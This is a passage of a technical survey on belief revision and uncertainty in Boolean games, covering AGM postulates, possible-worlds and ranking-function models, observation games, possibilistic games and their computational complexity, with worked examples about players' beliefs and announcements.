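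Grant and colleagues contrast this case with announcements of single values, which they say cannot mislead. The (r, s) game already contradicts this claim for compound statements such as r ∨ s, and once beliefs can be formulas, the claim also fails for single variables. Suppose the electrician came but failed to repair the lamp, and household 1 wrongly believes that a visit means a working lamp. If the principal reveals only the visit, the household will falsely infer that the lamp works. The claim holds for single variables only if the agent assigns each variable a value independently of the others.

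The example is also incomplete, because subjective utility requires an assumed value for every environment variable and household 1 has none for its street lamp. Grant and colleagues still describe the game as unstable before the announcement, which is correct if a household counts on light only when its beliefs guarantee it. If a household without an opinion assumed that its street lamp worked, the game would be stable from the start. Grant and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the next part of the article, where they turn to sets of valuations.

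The principal also has far more announcements to choose from. With four environment variables, there are 15 ways to reveal one or more of their values to everyone, but 32,768 true statements, counting logically equivalent ones once. Grant and colleagues do not determine how hard it is to find a statement that stabilises a game.

### What a rational update should satisfy

Philosophers and computer scientists have studied such updates as belief revision since the 1980s. The dominant theory, AGM, goes back to a 1985 article by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six basic postulates for revision and two supplementary ones, Superexpansion and Subexpansion. To apply these postulates here, we count an agent as believing everything that follows from its set of clauses. In the table, A and B are announcements.

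| Postulate | Requirement | Optimistic | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | The agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs | yes | yes |
| Success | The agent believes the announcement | yes | yes |
| Inclusion | Every new belief follows from the old beliefs and the announcement | yes | yes |
| Vacuity | If the announcement contradicts nothing, the agent just adds it | yes | yes |
| Consistency | A consistent announcement leads to consistent beliefs | no | yes |
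| Extensionality | Equivalent announcements lead to equivalent beliefs | yes | yes |
| Superexpansion | Revising by "A and B" yields nothing beyond what follows from revising by A and then adding B | no | no |
| Subexpansion | If B is consistent with the beliefs after A, revising by "A and B" yields everything that follows from revising by A and then adding B | no | no |

The example of the driver who hears that at most one pass is open shows that the optimistic update fails Consistency. Both updates meet Extensionality, which concerns only how the principal words the announcement. The result can still depend on how the agent words its own beliefs, because some sets of clauses have several minimal disjunctive forms, while Grant and colleagues assume that each set has only one. For example, "p, q and r have the same value" can be written as "if p then q, if q then r, if r then p" or as "if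 p then r, if r then q, if q then p". Suppose that the agent also believes t and then hears that if t is true, p is true and q is false. A cautious agent with the first wording still believes "if q then r" afterwards, while one with the second wording does not.

The cautious update fails Superexpansion. Suppose a driver believes that two mountain passes, p and q, are open. If the driver hears that p is closed, the driver still believes that q is open. But if the driver first hears that the passes are not both open, the driver gives up both beliefs and does not regain the belief about q after hearing that p is closed. The driver loses that belief even though the first report adds no information to the second, since p being closed already implies that the passes are not both open.

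Three passes show the failure of Subexpansion. An optimistic driver who believes all three are open hears that p and q are not both open, and then that p and r are not both open. This driver concludes that p is closed and the others are open. After hearing both statements at once, the driver also considers it possible that only p is open. A cautious driver keeps r when the statements come one after the other and loses it when they come together. (The optimistic update also fails Superexpansion, for example when an agent believes a, b, c and d and hears first that neither a and b nor c and d are both true, and then that a and c are not both true.)

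*How Hard is it to Revise a Belief Base?* (Nebel, 1996) surveys revision schemes that start, as here, from a finite set of formulas. One of them, called "when in doubt, throw it out", is the cautious rule of deleting every belief involved in a conflict. Nebel notes that schemes of this kind generally fail the two supplementary postulates. Keeping the largest consistent sets of beliefs, the repair for the optimistic update, satisfies all eight postulates.

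### What revision costs

Nebel measures the computational difficulty of revision by how hard it is to decide whether a given formula follows from the revised beliefs. For the cautious rule, this problem is complete for Π2p, which is Σ2p with "yes" and "no" exchanged. The difficulty comes from both finding the beliefs that belong to conflicts and drawing conclusions from the rest. Limiting the length of the announcement does not make the problem easier. If every clause has at most one variable without a negation, the problem is still coNP-complete.

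The question is easier to decide under the rule of keeping the largest sets, although this rule satisfies more postulates. A polynomial-time algorithm can decide it using a number of queries to an NP solver that grows only logarithmically with the input's length, partly because the algorithm can find the size of the largest sets by binary search, without listing the conflicts.

These results apply to arbitrary sets of formulas. Agents in Grant and colleagues' model keep their beliefs in minimal disjunctive form, so they do some of the computation when they put beliefs into that form. This step is at least as hard as satisfiability because it reveals whether a set of clauses is contradictory.

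Updating can also make a belief formula longer. A driver who believes that twenty passes are open needs twenty clauses. An optimistic update on the news that at least one is closed replaces these with 190 disjunctions, one for each pair of passes, plus the announcement itself. A cautious update leaves only the announcement.

### Making the order irrelevant

The AGM postulates leave open how one revision should prepare the agent for the next. One response is to keep track of the agent's reasons for its beliefs. According to the encyclopedia, only beliefs that the agent holds for their own sake have independent standing in a belief base, and a derived belief disappears when it loses its support. A resident who stored "if the electrician came, the lamp works" instead of "the lamp works" would stop believing that the lamp works on learning that no electrician came. Belief bases do not help the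 driver who forgot an announcement, because that driver would still give up a true announcement as readily as an old error.

A more thorough answer comes from Delgrande, Dubois and Lang (2006), in *Iterated revision as prioritized merging*. They argue that if the world is not changing, the newest information has no special claim to be right. Someone who comes home to three phone messages from friends about a party should reach the same conclusions in whatever order the messages play. Historians may even trust older reports more, because their authors lived closer to the event. Delgrande and colleagues therefore attach a degree of reliability to each piece of information, including the agent's prior beliefs, and merge all of it at once, with more reliable information taking precedence. The usual practice of revising by one item after another is then the special case in which newer always means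 more reliable. (Other researchers have the agent change a ranking of possibilities with each announcement.)

This approach suits a truthful principal because all announcements can share the highest level of reliability, above the agent's original beliefs. The announcements are all true, so they cannot contradict one another, and their order no longer affects the result. The driver in the tunnel example then concludes that the pass is open, whichever announcement came first. However, the agent needs more memory, because it has to keep its original beliefs and every announcement instead of a single revised set.

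The misleading disjunction still deceives household 1 if it merges, because the announcement does not contradict its belief about the electrician, but merging makes the error easier to correct. If the principal later reveals that no electrician came, a household that updates step by step still believes in its street lamp, and the outcome stays stable. A household that merges gives up that belief. If it counts only on light that its beliefs guarantee, it depends on its neighbour again, and the game has no stable outcome.

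## Sets of possible valuations, from pessimistic players to Boolean observation games

Formula beliefs cause problems only when an announcement contradicts something the agent already believes. In the possible-worlds model that Grant and colleagues sketch at the end of their article, a true announcement never contradicts a belief. In this model, W_i is the set of valuations that player i has not ruled out, and the player believes a formula if it is true in every valuation in W_i.

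Suppose p means that the mountain pass is open, q means that the tunnel is open, and a driver's set contains "p true, q false" and "p false, q true". The driver believes that exactly one route is open but has no opinion on which. Every set of valuations corresponds to a formula, so sets can express exactly what formulas can. Sets and formulas differ in how they are updated. When an agent hears an announcement, it removes from its set every valuation in which the announcement is false. If the announcement is consistent with the agent's beliefs, the result is the same as adding a formula. The order of announcements doesn't matter, because the remaining valuations are those in which all the announcements are true.

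### Ignorance without error

Grant and colleagues require W_i to contain the actual valuation v_E, so the agent cannot have false beliefs. Any formula it believes is true in every valuation in W_i, including v_E. The agent can still be ignorant, because W_i may contain other valuations.

A belief function β_i corresponds to a set with a single member. With two environment variables there are four such sets, and the requirement that a set contain v_E excludes all but the one that is right about both variables. Eight of the fifteen non-empty sets contain v_E. Replacing β_i with these sets therefore allows an agent to be uncertain about the variables but not to have false beliefs about them.

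A true announcement never removes v_E, so the set never becomes empty, and the principal can no longer mislead household 1 with a true disjunction.

### When the truth is missing from the set

Without the requirement, the deluded Bob is possible again, but if Alice's friend tells him the truth, he removes his only valuation. Bob believes a formula if no valuation in his set makes it false, so once the set is empty, he believes every formula, including contradictions. He also has no valuation left to evaluate his goal with.

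When a mistaken agent's set W_i lacks v_E, announcing the values of all environment variables always empties the set, since only v_E satisfies the announcement. Announcing only some of the values may leave some valuations in the set, but it can also give the agent a new false belief. Suppose the pass is closed and the tunnel is open, but a driver is sure that they are either both open or both closed. The driver has no opinion on whether the pass is open until they hear that the tunnel is open, and then they conclude that the pass is open too.

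One crude repair is for the agent to adopt all valuations in which the announcement is true whenever the set would become empty. This works for Bob, who has only one variable to be wrong about. But a driver who is wrong about one pass and right about twenty others would lose her correct beliefs about all twenty. A better repair keeps the rejected valuations in reserve, ranked by plausibility.

### Knowledge and belief

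Jaakko Hintikka introduced the possible-worlds analysis of knowledge and belief in his book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Grant and colleagues take this analysis from *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995), a textbook by Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi. The two versions of the model correspond to the standard logics S5, for knowledge, and KD45, for belief.

| Principle | S5 (v_E is in W_i) | KD45 (W_i is not empty) |
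|---|---|---|
| The agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs | yes | yes |
| Whatever the agent believes is true | yes | no |
| The agent never believes both a formula and its negation | yes | yes |
| If the agent believes something, it believes that it does | yes | yes |
| If the agent does not believe something, it believes that it does not | yes | yes |

The last two principles hold because the agent's beliefs depend only on W_i, which stays the same whichever of its members is the actual valuation. Hintikka rejected the last one for knowledge. The deluded Bob does not know that Alice likes him, since she doesn't, but he is also unaware that he does not know it, which S5 rules out. The first principle is unrealistic in both logics, because it implies that anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic also believes every theorem.

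The empty set is a problem because true announcements preserve the condition for S5 but can break the condition for KD45.

Grant and colleagues use only part of this framework. A valuation of the environment variables does not describe what other players believe, so Alice's set cannot represent her uncertainty about whether her friend has spoken to Bob. In the textbook's models, every possible world also has a set of worlds that each agent considers possible there, so Alice can consider both a world in which Bob knows the truth and one in which he does not.

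### Choosing without an opinion

With a set, a player's goal may hold in some valuations and fail in others, so the player also needs a decision rule. Grant and colleagues see "no clearcut answer" to the question of which rule to use. They suggest a pessimistic one, which gives an outcome the lowest utility it has in any valuation the player considers possible:

û_i(v_1, …, v_n) = min { u_i(v_1, …, v_n, v′) : v′ ∈ W_i }

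The player's own choice fixes its costs, so these utilities can differ only in whether the goal holds. Each is either 1 + μ_i − c_i or −c_i, and the minimum is the first value only if the goal holds throughout W_i. A pessimistic player therefore counts its goal as achieved exactly when it believes the outcome achieves it. An optimistic player would take the maximum instead, and would count its goal as achieved unless it believed the outcome did not achieve it.

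If Bob has no opinion on whether Alice likes him, he considers it possible that ALB is false, in which case his goal, ALB ∧ (PB ↔ PA), fails in every outcome. A pessimistic Bob therefore stays at home, Alice goes out, and this is the only stable outcome. An optimistic Bob evaluates every outcome as if ALB were true, so he again tries to match Alice's choice, and the game has no stable outcome.

So whether the game is stable depends on the decision rule, just as it depended on the modeller's invented opinion with belief functions. A pessimistic Bob acts as if he were certain that Alice does not like him, and an optimistic Bob acts as if he were certain that she does.

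Other cases show more of a difference. Suppose a walker wants to have an umbrella if it rains and a sunhat if it doesn't, and carrying either costs 1. Someone with a belief function takes one of the two. A pessimist with no opinion on the weather takes both, which guarantees the goal and gives a utility of 1, while taking only one gives −1 and taking neither gives 0. No belief function leads to this choice. (An optimist takes one and does not mind which.)

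Sets thus let a player hedge, but only in an extreme way. Because goals rank above costs, a pessimistic player accepts any cost to guarantee its goal, even if only one valuation in W_i makes that cost necessary. If Bob thinks it very unlikely, but possible, that Alice does not like him, he stays at home, just as he does when he has no idea whether she likes him.

A true announcement can make a stable game unstable even if nobody has ever held a false belief. Suppose Alice likes Bob but wants an evening without him. If Bob is pessimistic and has no opinion about whether she likes him, he stays at home and the game is stable. If her friend tells him that she does, his goal reduces to PB ↔ PA. He then tries to be where Alice is while she tries to avoid him, so the game is no longer stable. The original stability depended only on Bob's ignorance, whereas in the (r, s) game the stability that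 a second true announcement destroyed depended on a false belief.

### Boolean observation games

In the games so far, a principal gives out the information, but in van Ditmarsch and Simon's Boolean observation games, the players do. No player controls any variable's value. Each variable has a fixed value that exactly one player can see, and that player decides whom to show it to. Players can withhold a value but cannot lie about it, and everyone sees who shows which variable to whom.

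At the start, a player considers possible every valuation that agrees with what it can see. If the other players observe k variables between them, there are 2^k such valuations. When another player reveals a variable, the player removes the valuations that give that variable the wrong value. The actual valuation always remains, so a player may not know a variable's value but never holds a false belief, as in S5.

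The goals concern what players know. A goal can require player 1 to know that p is true, or player 2 not to know whether player 1 knows it. A player can therefore aim for secrecy. Van Ditmarsch and Simon mention an eavesdropper who tries to read the code that a bank has sent to a customer's phone.

In their main example, Tony knows whether he is in love with Maria, and Maria knows whether she is in love with Tony, but neither knows the other's feelings. They share a goal, which depends on the facts.

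| Tony is in love | Maria is in love | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | Both reveal their feelings |
| yes | no | Maria reveals hers, Tony does not |
| no | yes | Neither reveals anything |
| no | no | Tony reveals his, Maria does not |

Tony should speak if their feelings match, and Maria should speak if Tony is in love. But neither can see the other's feelings, so each player's strategy can depend only on their own. Tony has four strategies: always speak, never speak, speak only if he is in love, or speak only if he is not. Maria also has four, so there are sixteen combinations.

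When Tony is in love, he could be in either of the first two rows of the table. To judge whether another strategy would be better, he has to compare two pairs of results, one for each row. Van Ditmarsch and Simon define four ways of making this comparison, and a combination of strategies is an equilibrium if no player, whatever its own feelings, has reason to switch.

| Rule | A player switches if this | Equilibria among the sixteen |
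|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | improves the worst result it considers possible | 16 |
| Optimist | improves the best result it considers possible | 6 |
| Realist | increases the number of possible cases in which it achieves its goal | 6 |
| Maximal | turns failure into success in at least one possible case | 2 |

The numbers in the last column come from checking the sixteen combinations one by one, and they differ from the published ones. Van Ditmarsch and Simon state that all sixteen are equilibria under the first three rules and that none is under the fourth. They argue that a player always succeeds in one of the two cases they consider possible and fails in the other. But suppose Tony always speaks and Maria speaks only if she is not in love. If Tony is in love, he fails in both cases, because when Maria loves him, she wrongly keeps silent, and when she doesn't, he should have kept silent.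 By staying silent he would succeed in the second case, so an optimist or a realist would switch.

The claim about pessimists is correct. Tony must do opposite things to succeed in the first two rows, so no strategy guarantees success in both, and his worst result is always failure. The same holds for the last two rows and for Maria. In the pub game, a pessimist unsure of success still had a reason to stay at home, because drinks cost money. Observation games have no equivalent expense, so a pessimist with no guarantee of success is indifferent between all its options.

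In one of the two maximal equilibria, Tony always speaks and Maria speaks only if she is in love. They achieve their goal whenever their feelings match, so if they love each other, both find out. If their feelings differ, both do the wrong thing, and neither could fix this by acting differently alone. In the other equilibrium, Tony never speaks and Maria speaks only if she is not in love. They then achieve their goal exactly when their feelings differ. Van Ditmarsch and Simon prove that a combination is a maximal equilibrium if and only if it would remain an equilibrium if everyone knew the actual valuation. Every maximal equilibrium is therefore also an equilibrium under the other three rules.

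The pessimist rule is a version of a criterion that the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in the 1940s. The realist rule is equivalent to giving every possible valuation the same probability. It goes back to Laplace's principle that we should treat possibilities alike unless we have a reason to favour one.

### When an equilibrium exists

Private observations can produce equilibria in games that otherwise have none. In another example from van Ditmarsch and Simon, two players, Odd and Even, each shake a penny under a cup, look at it, and decide whether to show it to the other. Even wins if both show their pennies or if neither does, and Odd wins otherwise. This is Matching Pennies again, and if the players ignore what they see under the cup, one of them always wants to switch.

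But suppose each player shows the penny only if it has landed heads. Odd then cannot tell whether Even will show, so either choice wins in one case and loses in the other. Switching improves neither Odd's worst result nor Odd's best, and the same is true for Even. This pair of strategies is therefore an equilibrium for pessimists and optimists, though not under the maximal rule. The hidden penny serves as a random choice, like those players can make in ordinary games under Nash's theorem.

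This is a knowing-whether game, in which success depends only on who learns which variables, not on their values. Two-player games of this kind always have a pessimist equilibrium. Van Ditmarsch and Simon describe an eight-player game that has none and leave open whether a counterexample exists with three to seven players.

If every goal only requires people to know things, revealing everything is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by withholding anything. For goals that also involve secrecy, van Ditmarsch and Simon distinguish four kinds of requirement, according to whether someone must know a variable or must not know it, and whether the variable is the player's own or another player's. Pessimist and optimist equilibria exist if each player's goal omits at least one of the four kinds and each player will know afterwards whether their goal has been achieved. Tony and Maria's goals do not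 meet the second condition. If Tony is in love and Maria has kept silent, he knows that they have failed, but if he is not in love and both have kept silent, he cannot tell.

Players may also be unable to tell whether they are in an equilibrium. *Verifiable Equilibria in Boolean Games* (Ågotnes, Harrenstein and colleagues, 2013) considers games with several equilibria, only one of which gives the players enough information to recognise it, and argues that this is a reason to expect players to choose that one. Suppose that Alice and Bob only want to make the same choice and that drinks are free. They succeed if both go to the pub or both stay at home. They can verify only the pub outcome, because they can see each other there, whereas neither can see from home whether the other has gone out. The pub may therefore be the natural place to coordinate. The paper defines three increasingly strong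 forms of verifiability, determines how hard each is to check, and expresses their existence in a logic of knowledge.

### The cost of sets

With m environment variables, a set can contain up to 2^m valuations, and there are 2^(2^m) − 1 non-empty sets. A partial assignment, which marks each variable as true, false or unknown, is more compact than a set and falls between sets and belief functions. There are 3^m partial assignments.

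| Environment variables | Belief functions | Partial assignments | Non-empty sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 255 |
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 65,535 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3,486,784,401 | a number with 315,653 digits |

A formula can describe a large set of valuations briefly. For example, a player with no opinion on twenty variables considers over a million valuations possible, and the formula "true" describes them all. However, a short description can make it harder to check whether an outcome is stable.

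Grant and colleagues give no complexity results for sets, so the first three rows of the next table are derived from their definitions. The other rows are results by van Ditmarsch and Simon, and they are for the maximal rule where the choice of rule matters. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. NEXPTIME is like NP except that the proofs of "yes" may be exponentially long. Σ3p is one level above Σ2p.

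| Players and input | Is this outcome stable? | Does a stable outcome exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimists or optimists, sets written out (derived) | coNP-complete | Σ2p-complete |
| Pessimists, sets as formulas (derived) | Π2p-complete | Σ3p-complete |
| Optimists, sets as formulas (derived) | polynomial time with an NP solver | Σ2p-complete |
| Observation games, worlds written out | in coNP | in Σ2p |
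| Observation games, compact input | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Knowing-whether games, compact input | coNP-complete | Σ2p-complete |

For the first row, we get an ordinary Boolean game with costs by substituting each valuation in W_i into player i's goal and joining the resulting formulas with "and" for a pessimist or "or" for an optimist. The complexity classes therefore stay the same as with belief functions, but the input may be far longer because each goal grows in proportion to the size of W_i.

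A pessimist plays as if an opponent chose the environment variables after everyone else had moved. If the set of possible valuations is given as a formula, deciding whether the pessimist has a choice that guarantees its goal is Σ2p-complete. Checking whether an outcome is stable is then Π2p-complete, because proving it unstable may require finding such a choice.

The Σ3p result follows from a variant of Matching Pennies. Given a formula ψ over three groups of variables, x, y and z, a standard Σ3p-complete problem is to decide whether there is a choice of x such that, for every choice of y, some choice of z makes ψ true. In the game, Player 1 controls x and a coin a, and Player 2 controls y and a coin b. Player 1 wants the coins to differ, while Player 2 wants them to match and ψ to be false. The environment controls z, neither player has any beliefs about z, and all actions are free.

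If a suitable x exists, player 1 can choose it and make the coins differ. Player 2 can't guarantee that ψ is false, so it has no reason to change anything, and the outcome is stable. If no suitable x exists, player 2 always has a y that guarantees that ψ is false. Player 2 then wants to match the coins whenever they differ, and player 1 wants to make them differ whenever they match, so no outcome is stable.

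An optimist plays as if it could choose the environment variables. An algorithm that guesses an outcome can guess favourable values for these variables at the same time, so the existence problem stays in Σ2p.

Observation games with compact input are harder because goals can nest knowledge. Checking whether Tony knows that Maria does not know something requires considering all of Tony's possible worlds and, for each of them, all of Maria's. Each further level of nesting adds another set of worlds to check. Finding an equilibrium also requires finding strategies, and a player who sees k variables needs an instruction for each of the 2^k combinations of values it may see. In this case the difficulty is certain, because NEXPTIME is known to contain problems outside NP. Knowing-whether games avoid this difficulty because their goals can be evaluated directly from who has shown what to whom.

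Partial assignments take at most two bits per variable. They can represent an agent that is wrong about one variable and ignorant about another. If announcements only reveal the values of variables, the agent can overwrite its old entries and will always consider at least one valuation possible. Grant and colleagues use such beliefs, without naming them, in their example of household 1, which has a belief about the fourth variable but none about its street lamp. With two variables, partial assignments cover nine of the fifteen non-empty sets of valuations. In the other six, the variables are linked, as in "at least one of the two is true" and "both have the same value".

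Saving storage does not generally make stability easier to check. The hardness proofs for pessimists use players with no opinion on any environment variable, and a partial assignment can represent these players by marking every such variable as unknown. The problem becomes easier if goals are in conjunctive normal form, an "and" of "or" clauses. A pessimist can then fill in the values it believes, drop any clause that contains both an unknown variable and its negation, and delete the unknown variables from the remaining clauses. The result is an ordinary Boolean game, so checking stability is no harder than with belief functions. Bob's goal in this form is ALB ∧ (PB ∨ ¬PA) ∧ (¬PB ∨ PA). If he has no opinion on ALB, deleting it leaves the first clause empty. Nothing can satisfy an empty clause, so he stays at home.

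## Ranked possibilities: possibilistic Boolean games and ranking functions

A set of valuations shows only which ones an agent has ruled out. If the agent has ruled out the true one, announcements can eliminate all the others and leave it with the empty set. An agent that ranks all valuations by plausibility can fall back on the next most plausible ones when announcements eliminate its top-ranked ones. The ranking also expresses how strongly the agent believes something, without using probabilities.

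### Possibility and necessity

A possibility distribution π gives every valuation a number from 0 to 1. A valuation with 1 is fully possible, and one with 0 is impossible. At least one valuation must have 1, but several may, and an agent that knows nothing gives 1 to all of them. Two measures follow from π:

- The possibility Π(A) is the highest number of any valuation in which A is true.
- The necessity N(A) is 1 − Π(¬A). It measures how certain the agent is of A.

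In *Modelling Incomplete Information in Boolean Games using Possibilistic Logic*, De Clercq, Schockaert and colleagues (2018) give the example of a nation whose two neighbours may be armed.

| Which neighbours are armed | Possibility |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Only the first | 0.4 |
| Only the second | 0.4 |
| Neither | 0 |

It is fully possible that the first neighbour is armed. The most plausible valuation in which it is unarmed has possibility 0.4, so the nation is certain to degree 0.6 that the first neighbour is armed. The nation is certain to degree 1 that at least one neighbour is armed.

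Possibilistic logic describes such distributions compactly by attaching weights to formulas. This example needs only two formulas, "at least one is armed" with weight 1 and "both are armed" with weight 0.6. A valuation that violates no formula gets possibility 1, and any other gets 1 minus the highest weight among the formulas it violates. To test whether a conclusion holds with certainty 0.6, one discards all formulas with lower weights and applies ordinary logic to the rest, so the degrees add little computation.

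### Ranking functions

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn developed a similar theory in the 1980s. A ranking function κ gives each valuation a degree of disbelief, which is a natural number, or infinity if the agent rules the valuation out absolutely. At least one valuation has rank 0. A formula's rank is the lowest rank of any valuation in which it is true. The agent believes A if ¬A has a rank above 0, and has no opinion if A and ¬A both have rank 0.

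An agent with a ranking function never believes both A and ¬A, and if it believes two things, it also believes both together. *Ranking Theory*, by Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn, points out that this remains true if belief requires a rank above some positive threshold, rather than just above 0. A probability threshold gives no such guarantee. With a threshold of 0.99 and a lottery of 1,000 tickets, one of which wins, an agent would believe of each ticket that it loses, and also that one of them wins.

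Possibility distributions and ranking functions have the same basic structure, with high possibility corresponding to low rank. They differ mainly in how beliefs change. *A Survey of Ranking Theory* (Spohn, 2009) describes belief change as the reason for having ranks. A set would be enough to record only what an agent believes at one moment.

### Replacing a false belief

An agent with a ranking function updates on an announcement A by removing the valuations in which A is false and then subtracting the lowest remaining rank from the rank of each remaining valuation. The new rank of a proposition B is κ(B | A) = κ(A ∧ B) − κ(A).

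Suppose Bob gives rank 0 to "Alice likes me" and rank 2 to "Alice doesn't like me". When her friend truthfully tells him that she doesn't, he removes the first valuation. The second now has the lowest rank, and he subtracts 2 to bring it to 0, so his false belief is replaced with a true one. The update fails only if he had given the truth an infinite rank, because he would then have to subtract infinity from infinity.

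With one variable, this achieves no more than overwriting a value. The advantage appears in the (r, s) game, where r is false, s is true, and agent 1 believes the opposite of both. Suppose the agent has also learnt from a good source that at least one of r and s is true. Its ranks could be as follows.

| Valuation | Rank at first | Rank after hearing that r is false |
|---|---|---|
| r true, s false | 0 | removed |
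| Both true | 1 | removed |
| r false, s true | 2 | 0 |
| Both false | 4 | 2 |

Agent 1 now concludes that s is true, which it could not do with a belief function. It keeps trying to match agent 2, so announcing r no longer stabilises the game. No other true announcement does either, because the actual valuation always remains possible and ranks ahead of "both false". Agent 1 therefore never stops believing r ∨ s.

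The order of true announcements doesn't matter, because they remove the same valuations in any order and leave the distances between the others unchanged. Spohn also notes that updating this way satisfies the standard postulates for belief revision.

However, an agent that permanently removes valuations can never recover from a lie. *Belief Revision II* (Huber, 2013) gives Spohn's more careful rule, which lets the agent choose how firmly to accept new information. If Bob accepts his informant's word with firmness 1, he shifts the ranks of the valuations that agree with it so that the lowest is 0, and the ranks of those that disagree so that the lowest is 1. He now believes that Alice does not like him, but he can still change his mind if a stronger source contradicts the informant.

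How many beliefs an agent keeps after learning that one is false depends on how finely it has ranked the valuations it rejected. Suppose a driver believes that 21 passes are open and is wrong only about the first. If she stores these beliefs as 21 formulas in possibilistic logic, each with weight 0.6, every valuation with at least one closed pass gets a possibility of 0.4. When she hears that the first pass is closed, all the remaining valuations are equally plausible, so she loses her correct beliefs about the other 20.

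She would keep them if each valuation's rank were the number of passes closed in it. After the announcement, the best remaining valuation would then be the one in which only the first pass is closed. This ranking leads to the same beliefs as the rule that repaired the optimistic update for formulas, which keeps the largest sets of old beliefs consistent with the announcement.

### Acting on a graded belief

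If Bob considers only his most plausible valuations, he acts like someone with a belief function or a set, and the strength of his belief has no effect on his choice. Ben Amor, Fargier and colleagues (2019), in *Possibilistic Games with Incomplete Information*, use a cautious rule that takes it into account. It gives a choice the value

min over all valuations v of max(1 − π(v), u(v)),

where u(v) is the utility of the result in v, on a scale from 0 to 1. A bad result thus lowers the value of a choice only as far as the agent considers that result possible.

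Suppose Bob's utility is 1 if he achieves his goal at home, 0.7 if he achieves it at the pub, 0.5 if he fails at home and 0 if he fails at the pub. Alice is at the pub, and Bob considers it fully possible that she likes him.

| Possibility that Alice does not like him | Value of joining her | Value of staying at home | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | min(0.7, 0.6) = 0.6 | 0.5 | pub |
| 0.6 | min(0.7, 0.4) = 0.4 | 0.5 | home |

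In both rows, Bob believes that Alice likes him, but only in the first is he certain enough to risk the price of the drinks. If she stays at home, so does he in either row. In the first row he therefore tries to match her choice, and the game has no stable outcome. In the second he always stays at home, and the outcome in which Alice goes out is stable. Neither a belief function nor a set can represent this difference in certainty.

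The rule compares a certainty of 0.6 with a utility of 0.5, so both must be on the same scale. If the modeller had assigned failing at home a utility of 0.65 instead of 0.5, the first Bob would have stayed at home too.

### When players do not know each other's goals

Most work that combines possibility theory with Boolean games is about uncertainty over other players' goals rather than over the values of variables. In De Clercq and colleagues' games, the players together control all the variables, but each is unsure what the others want. Each player has a list of goals in order of priority, and its utility depends on the most important goal it achieves.

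In their example, a different Alice and Bob each choose between a sports game and the theatre. Both most want to go out together. Failing that, Alice prefers the theatre and Bob the game. There are two equilibria, one where both go to the game and one where both go to the theatre, and each player likes them equally.

Now suppose they are unsure of each other's goals. Alice is certain to degree 0.8 that going to the game together would fully satisfy Bob, but only to degree 0.3 that going to the theatre together would. Bob is certain to degree 0.9 that Alice mainly wants his company. A player's certainty that an outcome is an equilibrium is the necessity, according to that player's beliefs, that the actual game is one where the outcome is an equilibrium. De Clercq and colleagues then take the lowest of the players' degrees.

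| Outcome | Alice's certainty | Bob's certainty | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the game | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Both at the theatre | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| One at each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They suggest that the players have a reason to choose the outcome with the highest degree, here the sports game. If no outcome is certain to be an equilibrium, the players can instead compare how possible it is that each outcome is one. Taking the lowest degree assumes that 0.8 means the same to both players, which is doubtful. Kern-Isberner and colleagues report that ranks can in principle be measured from how an agent gives up beliefs, but only up to a constant factor, which they note makes comparisons between people a problem.

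The players' beliefs may be false. In another version, Alice is certain that Bob would rather attend the game alone than join her at the theatre. She is wrong, so she overlooks the second equilibrium, but both players are still certain of the first. If Bob then suggested the theatre, Alice would have reason to think that she had misjudged him. But she could update in the way described above only if she had given his real preferences at least a small positive degree of possibility, and she gave them 0.

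De Clercq and colleagues also use the degrees to express how much another player wants something. Each player then has a set of utility functions that the other might have, but doesn't rank them by how possible they are. An outcome is a known equilibrium if every player knows that nobody could do better by changing only their own choices, and a possible equilibrium if every player considers this possible.

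In the example for this reading, Alice and Bob can drive to the beach or the forest, and Alice decides whether to bring the dog. Both trips with the dog are equilibria, but only the beach trip is a known equilibrium, because Alice knows how Bob feels about the beach but not whether he would enjoy the forest. It is a known equilibrium even though Bob wrongly thinks that going to the beach together with the dog is Alice's first choice, when it is her second.

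False beliefs can do more damage in negotiations. Under De Clercq and colleagues' rules, a player may reject an offer only by making a counteroffer that it believes is fair. If all beliefs are correct, each counteroffer is fairer than the last, and the talks end. Players with false beliefs may exchange the same two offers forever. A player who knows nothing about the others' goals can never show that a counteroffer is fair, so it has to accept any offer.

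### Why deciding is no harder, and what carries over

De Clercq and colleagues prove that it is Σ2p-complete to decide whether some outcome is an equilibrium with at least a given degree of necessity, or of possibility. The same holds for known and possible equilibria. All four problems are as hard as finding a pure equilibrium when everyone knows everyone's goals. An algorithm can guess an outcome and then check each player's beliefs about each of the others with an NP solver. Weighted formulas compactly describe the games that a player considers possible, so the algorithm does not have to go through them all.

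Some of this applies to environment variables. In the pub game, Bob's goal depends on whether he believes that Alice likes him. If Alice does not know whether her friend has spoken to him, she is in effect unsure of his goal. If the friend has spoken to him and Alice is certain of this to degree 0.6, then "Alice at the pub, Bob at home" is an equilibrium with necessity 0.6. The models of Grant and colleagues cannot represent this doubt.

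The complexity result does not apply to a player who is unsure about an environment variable in its own goal. A known equilibrium requires that no change of choice helps in any possible game, which can be checked with a single search for a counterexample. A cautious player with an uncertain goal must instead find out whether some choice works in every possible valuation. Since a set of possible valuations is a special case of a possibility distribution, this problem is at least as hard as the one for pessimists with sets given as formulas, which is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy than the problem with complete information.

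### Private information

Ben Amor and colleagues object that De Clercq and colleagues' degrees suit only games in which players learn everything before they act. In their own games, all players start with the same possibility distribution. Each player then receives private information, uses it to update the distribution, and chooses by the cautious rule.

In one example, a landlord receives a report on whether a tenant is honest.

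| | Report says "honest" | Report says "dishonest" |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant is honest | 1 | 0.25 |
| Tenant is dishonest | 0.5 | 0.75 |

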